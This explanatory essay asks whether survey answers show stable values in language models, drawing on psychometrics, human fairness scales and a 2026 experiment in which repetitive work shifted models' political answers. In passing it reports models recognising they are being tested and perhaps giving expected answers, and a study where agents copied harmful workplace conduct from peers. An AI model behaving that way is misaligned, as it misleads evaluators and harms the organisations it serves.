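# Whether a few survey answers can show that a language model has stable values or moral competence

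## From a survey answer to a claim about values

Opinion surveys often present people with a statement, such as "Incomes should be made more equal", and ask how far they agree, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Social scientists call a single question or statement with fixed answer options a survey item, and a graded agreement scale like this one a Likert scale. Researchers have recently given such items to large language models, the programs behind conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have treated the scores as evidence of the models' opinions or values. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work. Most of the studies that used American opinion polls found that the models' answers did not match the public's, and several reported that the models leaned left.

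Suppose a model answers the item about incomes with a 6. A reader might conclude that the model favours redistribution, that it values equality in general, or even that it has a sound sense of justice. These conclusions differ in strength, so a single answer cannot support them all equally. How much it supports any of them depends first on how the model produced the answer.

### How a model produces a 6

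A language model takes in text and produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Everything the model has before it when it answers makes up its context: the developer's standing instructions, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the item itself. From the context the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to these systems, put the relation in one line, which in words reads:

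P(next token | context) = f(context; θ)

Here f is the function the network computes, and θ stands for its weights, the billions of numbers the developer set through training.

Suppose the model that answered 6 gave the digits 4, 5, 6 and 7 probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.15. If the software always picks the most probable token, the answer is 6 on every run. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, the answer is 6 on about 55 runs in 100, and a researcher who asked only once would have a 20% chance of getting a 5. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares each one and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises the share of 6s to about 81 in 100. The researcher's settings can therefore account for part of how consistent an answer looks.

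Longer replies work in the same way. A text's generation probability is the probability that a model assigns to the whole text as its own reply. It is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in the context. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can change the final digit.

A model's weights do not change during a conversation, and nothing carries over from one session to the next unless it is added to the context, as some assistants do with notes from earlier conversations. A human respondent, by contrast, may answer 6 in March because she remembers answering 6 in January. When a model without such notes gives the same answer twice, the agreement comes from the same weights processing the same or similar text.

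The probabilities come from training, in which developers first teach a model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of books, articles and websites, then train it further on smaller sets of examples and on human judgements of its replies. A 6 on the income item could come from arguments about inequality in those books, articles and websites, or from raters who preferred a certain tone on social questions. It could also come from the questionnaire, if its items were in the training data. Ye and colleagues warn that a model may then simply reproduce what it memorized.

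### Answers, attitudes, values and competence

An answer is the option the model gives, in this case the 6. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable stance towards one object, such as a wealth tax or the levelling of incomes. Ma and colleagues use an older definition, which requires an object, an evaluation of it and an agent who makes the evaluation, and they count the model as the agent. A model can give an answer without having an attitude. For example, it might answer 6 without evaluating anything, because it has memorized a published table in which most respondents chose 6.

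A value is a broader, general priority, such as equality or liberty, that guides judgements and choices across many objects and situations. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used account of values in people. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), written for the European Social Survey, he defines values as "desirable, transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles in people's ...". He lists six features of values: they are beliefs bound up with feeling; they refer to desirable goals; they reach beyond particular actions and situations; they serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people; each person ranks them by importance; and when several are relevant, their relative importance guides action. In his scheme of ten basic values, equality belongs to universalism, alongside social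 justice and the protection of nature.

A person can hold an attitude without holding the value it seems to express. A voter may want more equal incomes because he fears unrest, a motive Schwartz would class as security, and not care about equality in schools, courts or medical care. A model could likewise steadily support levelling incomes and show no sign of concern for equality anywhere else. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer value priorities from particular attitude items because several different values may lie behind one opinion. For example, someone who picks freedom of speech as the country's most important goal may seem tolerant, but could be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control.

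Agreement scales have a further weakness on this account, because they measure how much a respondent agrees with an item but not how important the matter is relative to others. A respondent can endorse the income item without giving up anything else they value. Schwartz (2022) adds that people become aware of their values mainly when a decision has conflicting implications for values they cherish. An item that set equality against liberty or economic growth would come closer to measuring a priority than an item about equality alone.

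A value is stable if it keeps its direction and rough strength when wording, setting, role and occasion change in ways that should not matter. A stable value can still give different answers when relevant facts change. If a researcher adds to the context that everyone in the country already earns the same, a model ought to stop agreeing that incomes should be made more equal. A model can also express a value consistently within one conversation even if the value is not stable. It might favour equality on pay, schooling and health care, then rank equality below growth on all three in the next conversation, where the user introduces himself as an investor.

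Moral competence is the capacity to reach morally acceptable judgements or actions because of the considerations that matter morally. Moral performance is the production of acceptable outputs, whatever produces them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes the two in similar terms, but usage varies. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. That definition does not appear to require any particular reason for the action, although their tests do score reasoning. A model can also have stable values without being morally competent. Schwartz's ten basic values include power and hedonism, which are not specifically moral. Even a model with a stable preference for equal shares might divide a scarce medicine equally among ten patients when a tenth of a dose helps nobody.

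### Four steps from the 6 to the claim

The route from a single answer to the claim that a model has stable, morally grounded values runs through four steps:

1. The answer recurs. The evidence is repetition in fresh sessions, at the settings that ordinary users meet, and with small changes of wording that leave the meaning alone.
2. The answer reflects a general priority. This calls for questions about many other objects (schooling, inheritance, voting, medical care) and for choices in which equality competes with something else.
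3. The priority persists across contexts and shows in conduct. Here a researcher has to vary the role, the conversation and the occasion, and then give the model something to do, such as dividing a budget, where the value would make a difference.
4. The priority rests on morally relevant reasons. To test this, one changes the details that bear on the moral question and those that do not, and checks whether the judgement moves with the former alone.

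More evidence for one step does not make up for missing evidence at another. A researcher who repeats the income item ten thousand times will know its answer distribution very precisely but will not know how the model answers questions about schooling or inheritance. Showing that the answer holds across a hundred topics does not show whether it holds after a long working session. A much-reported experiment in which repetitive work changed models' answers is evidence about this kind of persistence. The step to moral reasons differs from the others because the income item has no agreed correct answer. Some thoughtful people give it a 2 and others a 6, so neither score counts for or against competence.

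Decades of research partly support inferring people's priorities from their opinions. *A Unified Theory of Value-Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* argues that people's positions on public policy derive from two basic values that reach well beyond politics. If this is right, a few policy opinions give some information about a person's general priorities. But this evidence comes from studies of people and does not automatically apply to a language model. Ye and colleagues call this issue construct equivalence, where a construct is the unobserved property that a test aims to measure. The question is whether "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person.

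### Reliability and validity

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, distinguishes the reliability of a measurement from its validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. According to Shepard (2016), the American professional standards for testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score for a proposed use.

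A measurement can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a model answers 6 to any statement about society that comes with a seven-point agreement scale. It would give the income item a 6 on all of a hundred runs and give ten more statements in favour of equality a 6 as well, so its scores would be consistent across both runs and items. But it would also answer 6 to "Income differences should be larger", which would show that the scale had measured a habit of agreeing. The first eleven items could not reveal this, because a habit of agreeing and egalitarian values would produce the same score on all of them.

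Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) calls this problem construct-irrelevant variance, meaning reliable differences in scores that have nothing to do with the intended property, such as those caused by habitual ways of responding. The opposite problem, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test is too narrow to cover the property, as when a single question about incomes is used to measure how much a model values equality. Both problems matter because Messick treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same score of 6 may be good evidence that a model tends to agree with one sentence but poor evidence that it values equality.

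Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this idea into a procedure. According to Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, Kane asks researchers to first set out the chain of inferences from the score to the conclusion, and then examine each inference and its plausible rivals. Bolder conclusions need stronger support. Hathcoat gives the example of twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. Researchers need only fairly simple evidence to treat the scores as a record of achievement in one course, but much more to treat them as a measure of statistical aptitude. The four steps above are an argument of the kind Kane describes.

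*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a rival view, on which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A test could then be valid even if nobody has evidence that it is, or invalid despite a great deal of apparently good evidence. The income item would be a valid measure of egalitarianism only if the model has something that amounts to a priority on equality, and if changes in the strength of that priority change the score. Correlations between questionnaires do not establish this. Researchers need an account of how the attribute leads to the answer. Studying a single fixed model adds a difficulty, because an attribute that never varies cannot explain any variation in scores. A researcher would have to compare different models, or alter the supposed attribute inside one of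 them and observe the effect.

The two views differ on what "valid" should mean, though a supporter of Kane's approach can still adopt Borsboom's causal reading as one interpretation among others. The dispute matters less here, since anyone who reports that a model answered 6 because it values equality is making a causal claim and, on either view, needs evidence for the cause.

### Whose value it would be

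Anyone who claims that a model has values also needs to specify what has them. It could be the trained weights (which serve millions of conversations at once), the assistant character that users meet by default, or a single session. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account of the assistant character in which early training gives a model many possible personas (characters or roles in which it can answer) and later training selects and refines this one. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider these candidates and others for the related question of where a mind would be located, if there were one. They find the strongest cases for the model as it runs in one conversation and for two views built on personas. Against the weights, they cite the philosopher David Chalmers's objection that the same weights produce wildly different behaviour in different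 contexts.

The relevant evidence depends on whether the value is attributed to the model's weights, to the assistant character, or to a single session. If the value belongs to the weights, it should persist, at least in some form, when the model is told to play a ruthless landlord. If it belongs to the assistant character, the landlord's answers are irrelevant because they come from a different character, and the researcher should sample many ordinary conversations instead. If it belongs to a session, each session is a separate subject, so agreement between two sessions is not evidence that one subject is stable. Most public claims name a product and are most naturally read as claims about the assistant character. But a product name can mislead, since the service may route parts of one conversation to different models.

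Whether survey answers can show that a model has values depends on what having a value requires. Schwartz ties values to feeling. People who value independence, for example, become emotionally aroused when something threatens it. On a strict reading, no pattern of answers could show that a model has values until someone had settled whether it has feelings. On a less demanding view, a disposition is enough. Beckmann and Butlin describe interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Other philosophers would also look inside the system for a representation that functions as a belief or desire. Ye and colleagues define a construct in a language model behaviourally, as a systematic pattern of responses, and make no claim about experience.

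The dispositional view lets us investigate whether a model has values without settling whether it has a mind, and it places few limits on what a value can be made of. But it requires evidence from many situations, because it defines having a value as a pattern of judgement and conduct across them. A 6 on the income item samples that pattern at only one point.

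## An experiment in which repetitive work changed models' answers

Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, gave three language models the same political survey after easy work and after repetitive work. The models' answers were more critical of "the system" after the repetitive work. The economists published the result on Substack in February 2026, and newspapers in several countries covered it, often as news about what AI believes. Tedious editing has no obvious bearing on whether society needs rebuilding, so a model with stable values should answer much the same before and after it.

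### The task and the survey

The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, including three independent runs with Sonnet. They told the model in each session that it was "Worker C" on a four-person text-processing team, with the job of summarizing a technical document according to a strict rubric. They then varied four things independently:

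- The work. In half the sessions the manager accepted the summary quickly and gave clear, specific feedback. In the other half the manager rejected adequate summaries through five or six rounds, and explained only that the work still did not fully meet the rubric.
- The pay. After the task the model learned how the team had divided its credits: equally, unequally by performance, unequally by coin flip, or with more going to a system operated by a human.
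- The manager, who was respectful and collaborative in half the sessions and curt and hierarchical in the rest.
- The stakes. Half the sessions included a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

The researchers tested all 32 combinations of these conditions. That comes to 115 sessions per combination, or 23 in each of the five runs if the runs were equally large. The grinding work occurred equally often with every kind of pay, manager and threat, so a rude manager cannot explain an effect of the grinding work.

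Afterwards each model filled in a survey on a seven-point agreement scale. The survey covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and companies' obligations to AI. The models also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

The authors quote only one item, "Society needs radical restructuring". No full questionnaire, data or formal paper appears to be public. In *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*, an article for *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Imas defending publication on Substack on the grounds that the models in a study are old by the time a journal prints it. That is a fair reason to skip the journal, but the full questionnaire could have been posted as quickly as the essay.

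Because the wording of the items is missing, the change could have other explanations. If some items asked about "the system" without saying which, a model could have taken them to mean the four-person team. A lower score after five arbitrary rejections could then be a reasonable description of the job rather than a change in political attitude. Outsiders also can't check whether the items were worded in both directions, so that agreeing raised the score on some and lowered it on others. If they weren't, the models may simply have become more inclined to agree over a long exchange. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not become more favourable to unions or redistribution, which is some evidence against this explanation for those two models. Sonnet did, so the explanation remains possible for Sonnet.

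### How large the change was

Grinding work lowered the models' scores for system legitimacy. Hall, Imas and Nguyen put the raw differences at about 2% to 5% of the scale and call them "not large". On a scale from 1 to 7, that is a shift of 0.12 to 0.30 points if the percentages refer to the scale's six-point range. On a single item, where a model has to pick a whole number, a fall of 0.30 in the average could mean that the model answered 4 instead of 5 in 30 sessions out of 100 and its answers in the other 70 did not change.

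Every item in the legitimacy score moved, and the one about radical restructuring moved most. Of the three models, only Sonnet, which had the least progressive answers at baseline, also became more favourable to redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to agree that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. In the tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that best distinguished the grinding sessions from the light ones, though they may still have been rare.

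Pay and treatment made no big difference, which surprised the authors. Nguyen told Lichtenberg that he had expected agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) to drift towards Marxism if they did a lot of work for none of the reward. Of the four factors, pay decided by coin flip is the most closely related to the inequality items, but vague requests for revision changed the answers more. This makes it less likely that the models were reasoning from injustice in their own team to injustice in society.

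The change looks bigger in standardized terms. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. The largest d was −0.6, for Sonnet, with a minus sign because legitimacy fell. By the usual rule of thumb 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, and the authors call theirs medium to large. They do not state which raw shift goes with it. If it was the largest, the standard deviation follows:

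standard deviation = 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5 points

If the raw shift was only 0.12 points, the standard deviation was 0.2. Either way, Sonnet's scores varied little between sessions, which is a large part of why d is as high as it is.

In a survey of people, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ, because they have different incomes, upbringings and politics. In this experiment it reflects how much sessions of one model differ, because the software draws tokens at random and the researchers varied the pay, the manager and the stakes. All three runs with Sonnet questioned the same respondent, so the closest human counterpart would be a study that questioned one person hundreds of times and erased her memory in between. If people's answers to similar questions had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same 0.30-point shift would give a d of 0.2, which counts as small.

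The temperature setting and the number of items in a score can also change d while the shift in points stays the same. The model imagined earlier, which answered 6 on 55 runs in 100, has a standard deviation of 0.83 at a temperature of 1 and 0.51 at a temperature of 0.5, so a 0.30-point shift would give a d of 0.36 at the higher setting and 0.58 at the lower one. The authors do not report the temperature they used. Similarly, if four items each have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a 0.30-point shift on all four gives a d of 0.3 for each item and 0.6 for the average.

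The figure of 0.6 is still useful because it compares the size of the change with Sonnet's own variation. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen session after grinding work would show less faith in the system than one after light work about 66 times in 100. About a third of such comparisons would show the reverse, even though this was the largest effect.

### What the comparison can establish

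Something in the grinding sessions changed the models' answers. The researchers chose the conditions, and every session with a given model presumably began from the same weights, so the result can't come from pre-existing differences like those that affect the politics of people in good and bad jobs. Luck is also an implausible explanation, because if a run had 736 sessions, half of them grinding, the 95% confidence interval around a d of 0.6 would run from about 0.45 to 0.75.

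It is harder to say which part of the treatment changed the models' answers, because the grinding sessions combined more rounds, a longer context, vaguer feedback and unfair rejections. Hall also told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that agents in the light sessions were "lavished with more praise and better feedback". The authors do not describe a condition with six rounds of helpful comments, which would have separated the effect of repetition from that of unfairness, or a survey with no job before it, which would have shown the models' usual answers. Some of the gap may therefore come from praise raising the models' scores for legitimacy, and "overwork" may describe only part of the treatment.

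For the same reason, the experiment does not reveal a value that the models had beforehand. The answers after light work also come from a particular context, in which the model plays a worker with a satisfied boss. The repetitive work may have brought out an egalitarian value that was there all along, or it may have suggested a role in which such answers are normal, and either would produce the same change in the scores.

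The experiment also does not show a lasting change. The authors accept that a new session with no record of the old one "reverts to baseline", as one would expect when the model's weights have not changed. They did not report whether the repetitive work affected the models' behavior, for example by making the summaries worse or leading a model to refuse a task.

The result counts against treating a model's answers from one session as its stable values. If Sonnet averaged 5.0 on the restructuring item after light work and 5.3 after grinding work, a researcher who surveyed it only after grinding work, however often, could not tell that its average depended on the type of work.

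Yet both figures indicate mild agreement, and a shift of 0.30 points on a six-point range would usually not change a value's direction or rough strength. If an average is close to 4, the midpoint, however, a small shift could turn disagreement into agreement. The weak effects of pay and treatment are also consistent with a fairly steady baseline. But five or six rounds of revision are a mild disturbance, and a model whose answers barely change under them could answer very differently under a stronger one. The authors call their estimates conservative because the treatment was weak.

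### Notes passed to later sessions

A change in a model's answers would matter more to businesses that use agents if it lasted beyond one session. Many agents write down what they have learned in a "skills file" for later sessions to read. To test whether the change could be passed on this way, Hall, Imas and Nguyen ran a further 320 sessions, which they describe as more preliminary. After working under the different conditions, the models wrote two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves. New sessions then received these notes and did only the light version of the task. Those with a note from a grinding session gave more critical answers on average.

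The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always discussed the working conditions. The paper refers to "past trauma", and Nguyen offered Lichtenberg a loose comparison with trauma passed between generations. More simply, the note was part of the new session's context, just as the rejections had been part of the old one's. Presumably the same note written by a person would have had the same effect, and deleting it would have removed that effect.

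The instructions also encouraged this kind of content. An ordinary skills file records how to do a task, but the researchers asked for the most important things the model had "noticed, learned, or realized", and said that the reader would be working in a different setting, where tips about the rubric would be of little use. The result may not apply to files in which agents record only technical tips. But it shows that a note without any political content can shift political answers, so an operator who searched such files for political statements would miss that note.

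A note by Gemini 3 Pro became the best-known piece of evidence. Lichtenberg quotes its advice to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for "mechanisms of recourse". The longer passage in the paper is rather mild, since it also recommends that the future worker "simply execute the task as given" if no such mechanisms exist.

### The authors' caveats and their reply

Imas and his coauthors do not claim that the models are conscious. They think "roleplaying" accurately describes what happened, in that the grinding work led the models to adopt the persona of a frustrated worker. In Imas's own copy of the post, they put "preferences" in quotation marks when asking whether preferences drift. They also warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from one early study in which the models responded differently.

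The models may also have guessed what the survey was for. Models can often tell from the context that they are being tested, and the researchers saw clear evidence of this in some of what the models wrote. There are plenty of clues to the researchers' interests in a session where a manager rejects adequate work six times, a coin flip decides the pay and a questionnaire about unions follows. People who guess the purpose of an experiment sometimes give the answers they think the experimenter wants, and a model trained on accounts of such experiments might also produce the expected answers. A reader who commented on Imas's copy suspected that the clues made Marxist answers more likely, but allowed that they might work the other way.

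Hall, Imas and Nguyen argue that the practical consequences do not depend on whether a real attitude lies behind the answers. Agents may soon decide insurance claims, shortlist job applicants, draft budgets and arbitrate commercial disputes. If a role an agent picks up at work affects those decisions, it matters to the people concerned.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because it also needs the premise that decisions shift when survey answers do. Hall told Lichtenberg that "There's no gap between what these agents say and what they do", but said in the same interview that the team had not yet tested this. An agent whose legitimacy score has fallen by 0.30 points might still approve the same insurance claims. Making this reply also means giving up the stronger claim about values. If it doesn't matter what lies behind the answers, they are of interest as a possible warning about conduct,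 and their usefulness depends on how well they predict it.

### Headlines and follow-ups

The headline of Lichtenberg's article describes AI as "resentfully telling its masters" that society needs radical restructuring. The researchers wrote the statement about restructuring, and the models rated their agreement with it as a number. The article also says the models "strongly endorsed" the statement, but the researchers report only that agreement was stronger after grinding work than after light work. A rise from 2.0 to 2.3 would fit that description, even though both scores indicate disagreement.

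Other outlets attributed the change to mistreatment. Futurism blamed a "crappy boss", and ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) called the agents "mistreated" in its opening. This is partly fair, because a manager who keeps rejecting good work without explanation is a bad manager, but varying the manager's manner had no big effect. Gizmodo wrote that the agents toiled "for hours on end", whereas the authors describe five or six rounds of revision.

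The Spanish outlet OKDIARIO ran the boldest headline, on *Investigadores ponen a trabajar a ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini en condiciones laborales*, claiming that the three AIs wanted to found a union and ended up reducing their performance in protest. The paper reports no such fall in performance, and the OKDIARIO article is much more careful than its headline. elDiarioAR's *Ni las máquinas quieren laburar así* gave the 2% to 5% figure and said the average difference was not enormous.

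Mint's opinion piece *Can AI agents of the world unite?* treats the experiment as support for Marx's view that material conditions shape ideas. The pay results fit this view poorly. Marx's account of exploitation centers on who receives the product of the work, but changing how credits were divided had little effect on the models' answers.

The authors share some responsibility for the coverage. They put "Marxist" in their title, but by their own description the survey measured support for things like unions and redistribution, which many people who reject Marxism also favour. Hall later told Gilson that the grinding work moved the agents' attitudes "quite a bit", which fits the d of −0.6 better than a shift of at most 0.30 points.

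In May 2026 Hall announced follow-up experiments. ThePrint reported that they were under way in "Docker prisons" (Docker is software that isolates programs from the rest of a computer). In June Hall told Gilson that the team still wanted to connect the answers to behaviour. He gave the example of an agent that summarizes the news every day, and asked whether its summaries would change if it became more Marxist. No results from the follow-ups appear to be public as of early October 2026.

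A separate study, *Workerville* (2026), examines how agents behave in simulated organizations, using categories from research on employees who harm their workplace. Bad examples set by other agents increased every kind of harmful conduct measured, in all the models tested. The researchers attribute this conduct to the instructions, peer messages and stored memories that the models process, and warn that similar behaviour in people and agents can come from fundamentally different processes.

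## What short fairness scales can show about people

Hall, Imas and Nguyen have not published their questionnaire, so outsiders cannot check what its items measure. Researchers who study people's ideas of fairness have checked this for several short scales, including one with a single item for each fairness principle. Their results show why a few items are sometimes enough when the respondents are people, and how much evidence it took to establish that.

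Most surveys describe groups, which is easier than describing one person. Suppose people's answers to an item on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, and 60% of the variance is noise, such as a passing mood or a misread word. In a national sample of 1,700 people, the noise largely cancels out, and the average is accurate to within about 0.05 points. But for any one person, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.77 points, so someone who answers 4 today could easily answer 3 next week. A claim about a language model's values is a claim about one respondent, so it is harder to support than a claim about a group's average.

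### Four items on what makes a society fair

In 2018 and 2019 the European Social Survey, for which Schwartz wrote his proposal on values, put four items about fairness to 49,519 people in 29 countries. They are a shortened version of the Basic Social Justice Orientations scale, which had twelve items when researchers developed it in Germany. Adriaans and Fourré (2024), in *Basic Social Justice Orientations (BSJO) Scale*, give the wording and assess how well the short version works. Every item starts with "A society is fair when" and continues with one principle:

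- Equality: everyone has the same income and wealth.
- Need: society looks after the poor, whatever they give back.
- Equity: hard-working people earn more than others.
- Entitlement: people from high-status families enjoy privileges.

Respondents say how far they agree on a five-point scale. With 5 meaning complete agreement, the averages were 3.96 for equity, 3.89 for need, 3.39 for equality and 2.16 for entitlement. Many people evidently agree with more than one principle, and they can want both higher pay for hard workers and support for the poor without contradiction. A reader who saw only someone's answer on need could easily mistake that person for an egalitarian. Adriaans and Fourré advise against adding the four answers into a total, because the short version has only one item for each principle.

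To test reliability, researchers asked members of an online panel in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia to answer the items in the summer of 2017 and again about half a year later. The retest coefficients ranged from 0.32 to 0.65, which is low by the standards for tests that diagnose individuals. These coefficients are intraclass correlations, which here measure the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. Adriaans and Fourré reply that half a year is a long gap, that nobody knows how stable such views are, and that the coefficient also falls when people differ little from one another.

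The equity item had the lowest retest coefficients, yet in Estonia and Britain it also had the largest share of people who gave exactly the same answer twice. The coefficient depends on lasting differences between people, and this item shows few of them because almost everyone agrees that hard work should be rewarded.

When the researchers counted only whether people agreed, disagreed or were neutral, 60% to 82% gave the same kind of answer both times. Adriaans and Fourré conclude that the items reliably identify who agrees and who disagrees, though perhaps not how strongly. That conclusion seems too strong for the lower end of the range. If 75% of people agree with an item, 15% are neutral and 10% disagree, two unrelated sets of answers would match about 60% of the time.

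The evidence for validity is mainly correlations with answers to other questions. People who agreed more with the equality and need items favoured government action to reduce income differences more strongly, placed themselves further to the left, and judged the lowest incomes in their country to be more unfair. People who agreed more with entitlement tended to hold the opposite views. People with higher household incomes agreed less with equality, as self-interest would suggest, but the links with people's circumstances were small to moderate, so the answers do not merely reflect what people stand to gain.

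The equity item is harder to interpret. People who agreed with it were less favourable to redistribution in seven countries, including Britain and Sweden, but more favourable in fifteen, including France and Poland. Someone who thinks hard work should be rewarded may oppose redistribution because it takes money from hard workers, or support it because she doubts that the rich got their money by working hard. Answers to the equality item also vary by country. The average was 3.93 in Italy and 2.62 in Norway, where income differences are already small. Adriaans and Fourré suggest that people may endorse whichever principle would correct the inequalities they see. A Norwegian and an Italian could therefore care equally about equality but give different answers.

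### Unsettled opinions or noisy questions

A low retest coefficient can mean that people have settled views which the item measures badly, or that they have no settled views. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued for the second explanation. Many people's answers to policy questions changed so much between interviews that he doubted they had meaningful opinions. He also argued that many voters do not know which policies politicians group together as liberal or conservative. Later researchers in this tradition proposed that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind.

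Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, defended the first explanation. They averaged many items on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, and found that the averages were much more stable than single answers. With enough items, their stability approached that of party identification, which typically correlates at 0.75 to 0.85 between two waves of the American National Election Studies. People who knew a lot about politics were only slightly more stable than people who knew little, with an average difference of 0.15 in the correlations. We would expect a larger gap if the instability came from a lack of real opinions.

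The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, shows why averaging helps. If one item has reliability r, the average of n such items has reliability:

rₙ = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

If a survey item has a reliability of 0.4, 40% of the variance in answers reflects real differences between people and 60% is noise. Averaging four such items keeps the real differences but divides the noise variance by four, from 0.60 to 0.15. The reliability is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. With ten items the noise variance falls to 0.06 and the reliability rises to about 0.87, so most of the gain comes from the first few items.

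The formula assumes that the items are equivalent, meaning that each measures the same property equally well, and that their errors are independent. It could therefore apply to several items on the same principle, but not to the four items on a fair society, which measure different principles. If the original three items for each principle were equivalent and one item had a coefficient of 0.32, the average of the three would have a coefficient of 0.59.

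Adding items to a real scale often improves its reliability less than the formula predicts. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, examined six sets of interviews from the United States and Britain in which the same people answered four economic items twice. The correlation between the two interviews averaged 0.45 for single items. From this, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.77 for the four items together, but the actual correlation was 0.62. Perhaps the items were not equivalent, since a person can have firm views on taxing the rich and none on guaranteed jobs. Or some people may have changed their minds between interviews, which were up to five years apart, and averaging their answers to several items would not remove those changes.

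Freeder and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that Ansolabehere and his coauthors drew from averaging answers. Averaging removes random variation whatever its source, even if the person makes up a new answer each time. A stable average therefore shows that a person leans in some direction, but not that she has a settled view on any one item.

To separate the explanations, Freeder and colleagues checked whether respondents knew where the parties or candidates stood on the same four issues. Among people who placed them correctly on all four, the four-item scores from the two interviews correlated at 0.82 on average. Among people who got all four wrong or did not know, the correlation was only 0.34, even though averaging should have removed much of the noise for both groups. Bad questions would have affected both groups, so the researchers conclude that much of the instability comes from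 the opinions themselves. They estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

Better-informed people also have more extreme views, which raises correlations, but the result held when the researchers used other measures of stability. They leave open what causes it. Some people learn the parties' positions because they care about an issue, while others adopt their party's position, and both groups will give stable answers. The dispute continues. Freeze and Montgomery (2015) argue in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* that accounts of an unstable and incoherent public are overstated. But neither side treats one answer to one item as good evidence of a person's settled view.

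### Comparing answers with choices about money

People could give stable answers to fairness questions and still answer differently when someone's pay depends on it. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) tested whether they do, using a survey of 1,602 American adults in autumn 2022. Respondents saw pairs of people, described by gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and earnings, and used a slider to divide each pair's total earnings between the two. For half of the respondents, the exercise was hypothetical. The other half learned that one of the people was real and that one randomly chosen respondent's decision would set that person's earnings for a month. The researchers had hired this person for the study, on pay that could end up anywhere from $500 to $5,700.

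The real stakes made little difference. For the five pairs that every respondent judged, the average gap between the two people's earnings differed between the groups by $8 to $264, and none of these differences was statistically significant. As a share of the pair's money, the largest difference was 1.1 percentage points. Larger effects are still possible, since the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −$560 to $980 for the least precise of the five estimates. Each decision also had at most about a 1 in 4,000 chance of counting, because the group had about 800 people who each made at least five decisions. Respondents divided other people's money, so the result covers impartial judgement and not willingness to give up one's own money.

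A week later, 44% of the respondents came back and judged three of the same pairs again, mixed in with new ones. The two sets of judgements correlated at 0.61, but the correlation for any single pair was only 0.33 to 0.41. Hufe and Weishaar attribute the lower figures to the noise in a single judgement. The 0.61 is also higher because it pools all the pairs, and respondents on average favoured a much larger difference in earnings for some pairs than for others. If everyone held the same opinion of each pair and their answers differed only by noise, the pooled correlation would still be positive, but the single-pair correlations would be zero. The pooled figure therefore partly reflects how consistently people distinguish between cases, and the lower figures are a better guide to how well one judgement identifies a person's own view.

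The judgements also show that knowing someone's general principle may help little in predicting how they judge particular cases. In the hypothetical group, about 2% of respondents split the money equally in nearly every case, and about 9% nearly always left the earnings as they were. The remaining 89% did neither consistently, and respondents generally considered features such as education and working hours. Even if someone in this majority sincerely agreed or disagreed that fairness means equal incomes, we could not predict from her answer how she would divide a given pair's earnings.

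In *Measuring Hearts and Minds*, Epper and Mitrouchev (2025) measured people's choices and then looked for survey items that predicted them. They analysed decisions by 502 American adults, who each chose 20 times how to divide money with an anonymous person, with seven options each time. In one decision, the options ranged from 540 points for themselves and 360 for the other person to the reverse. The researchers paid out one decision at random, so respondents had a reason to choose what they preferred, although the bonus was at most about £7. Based on their choices, 36% were mostly selfish, 32% were averse to inequality and 31% were altruistic.

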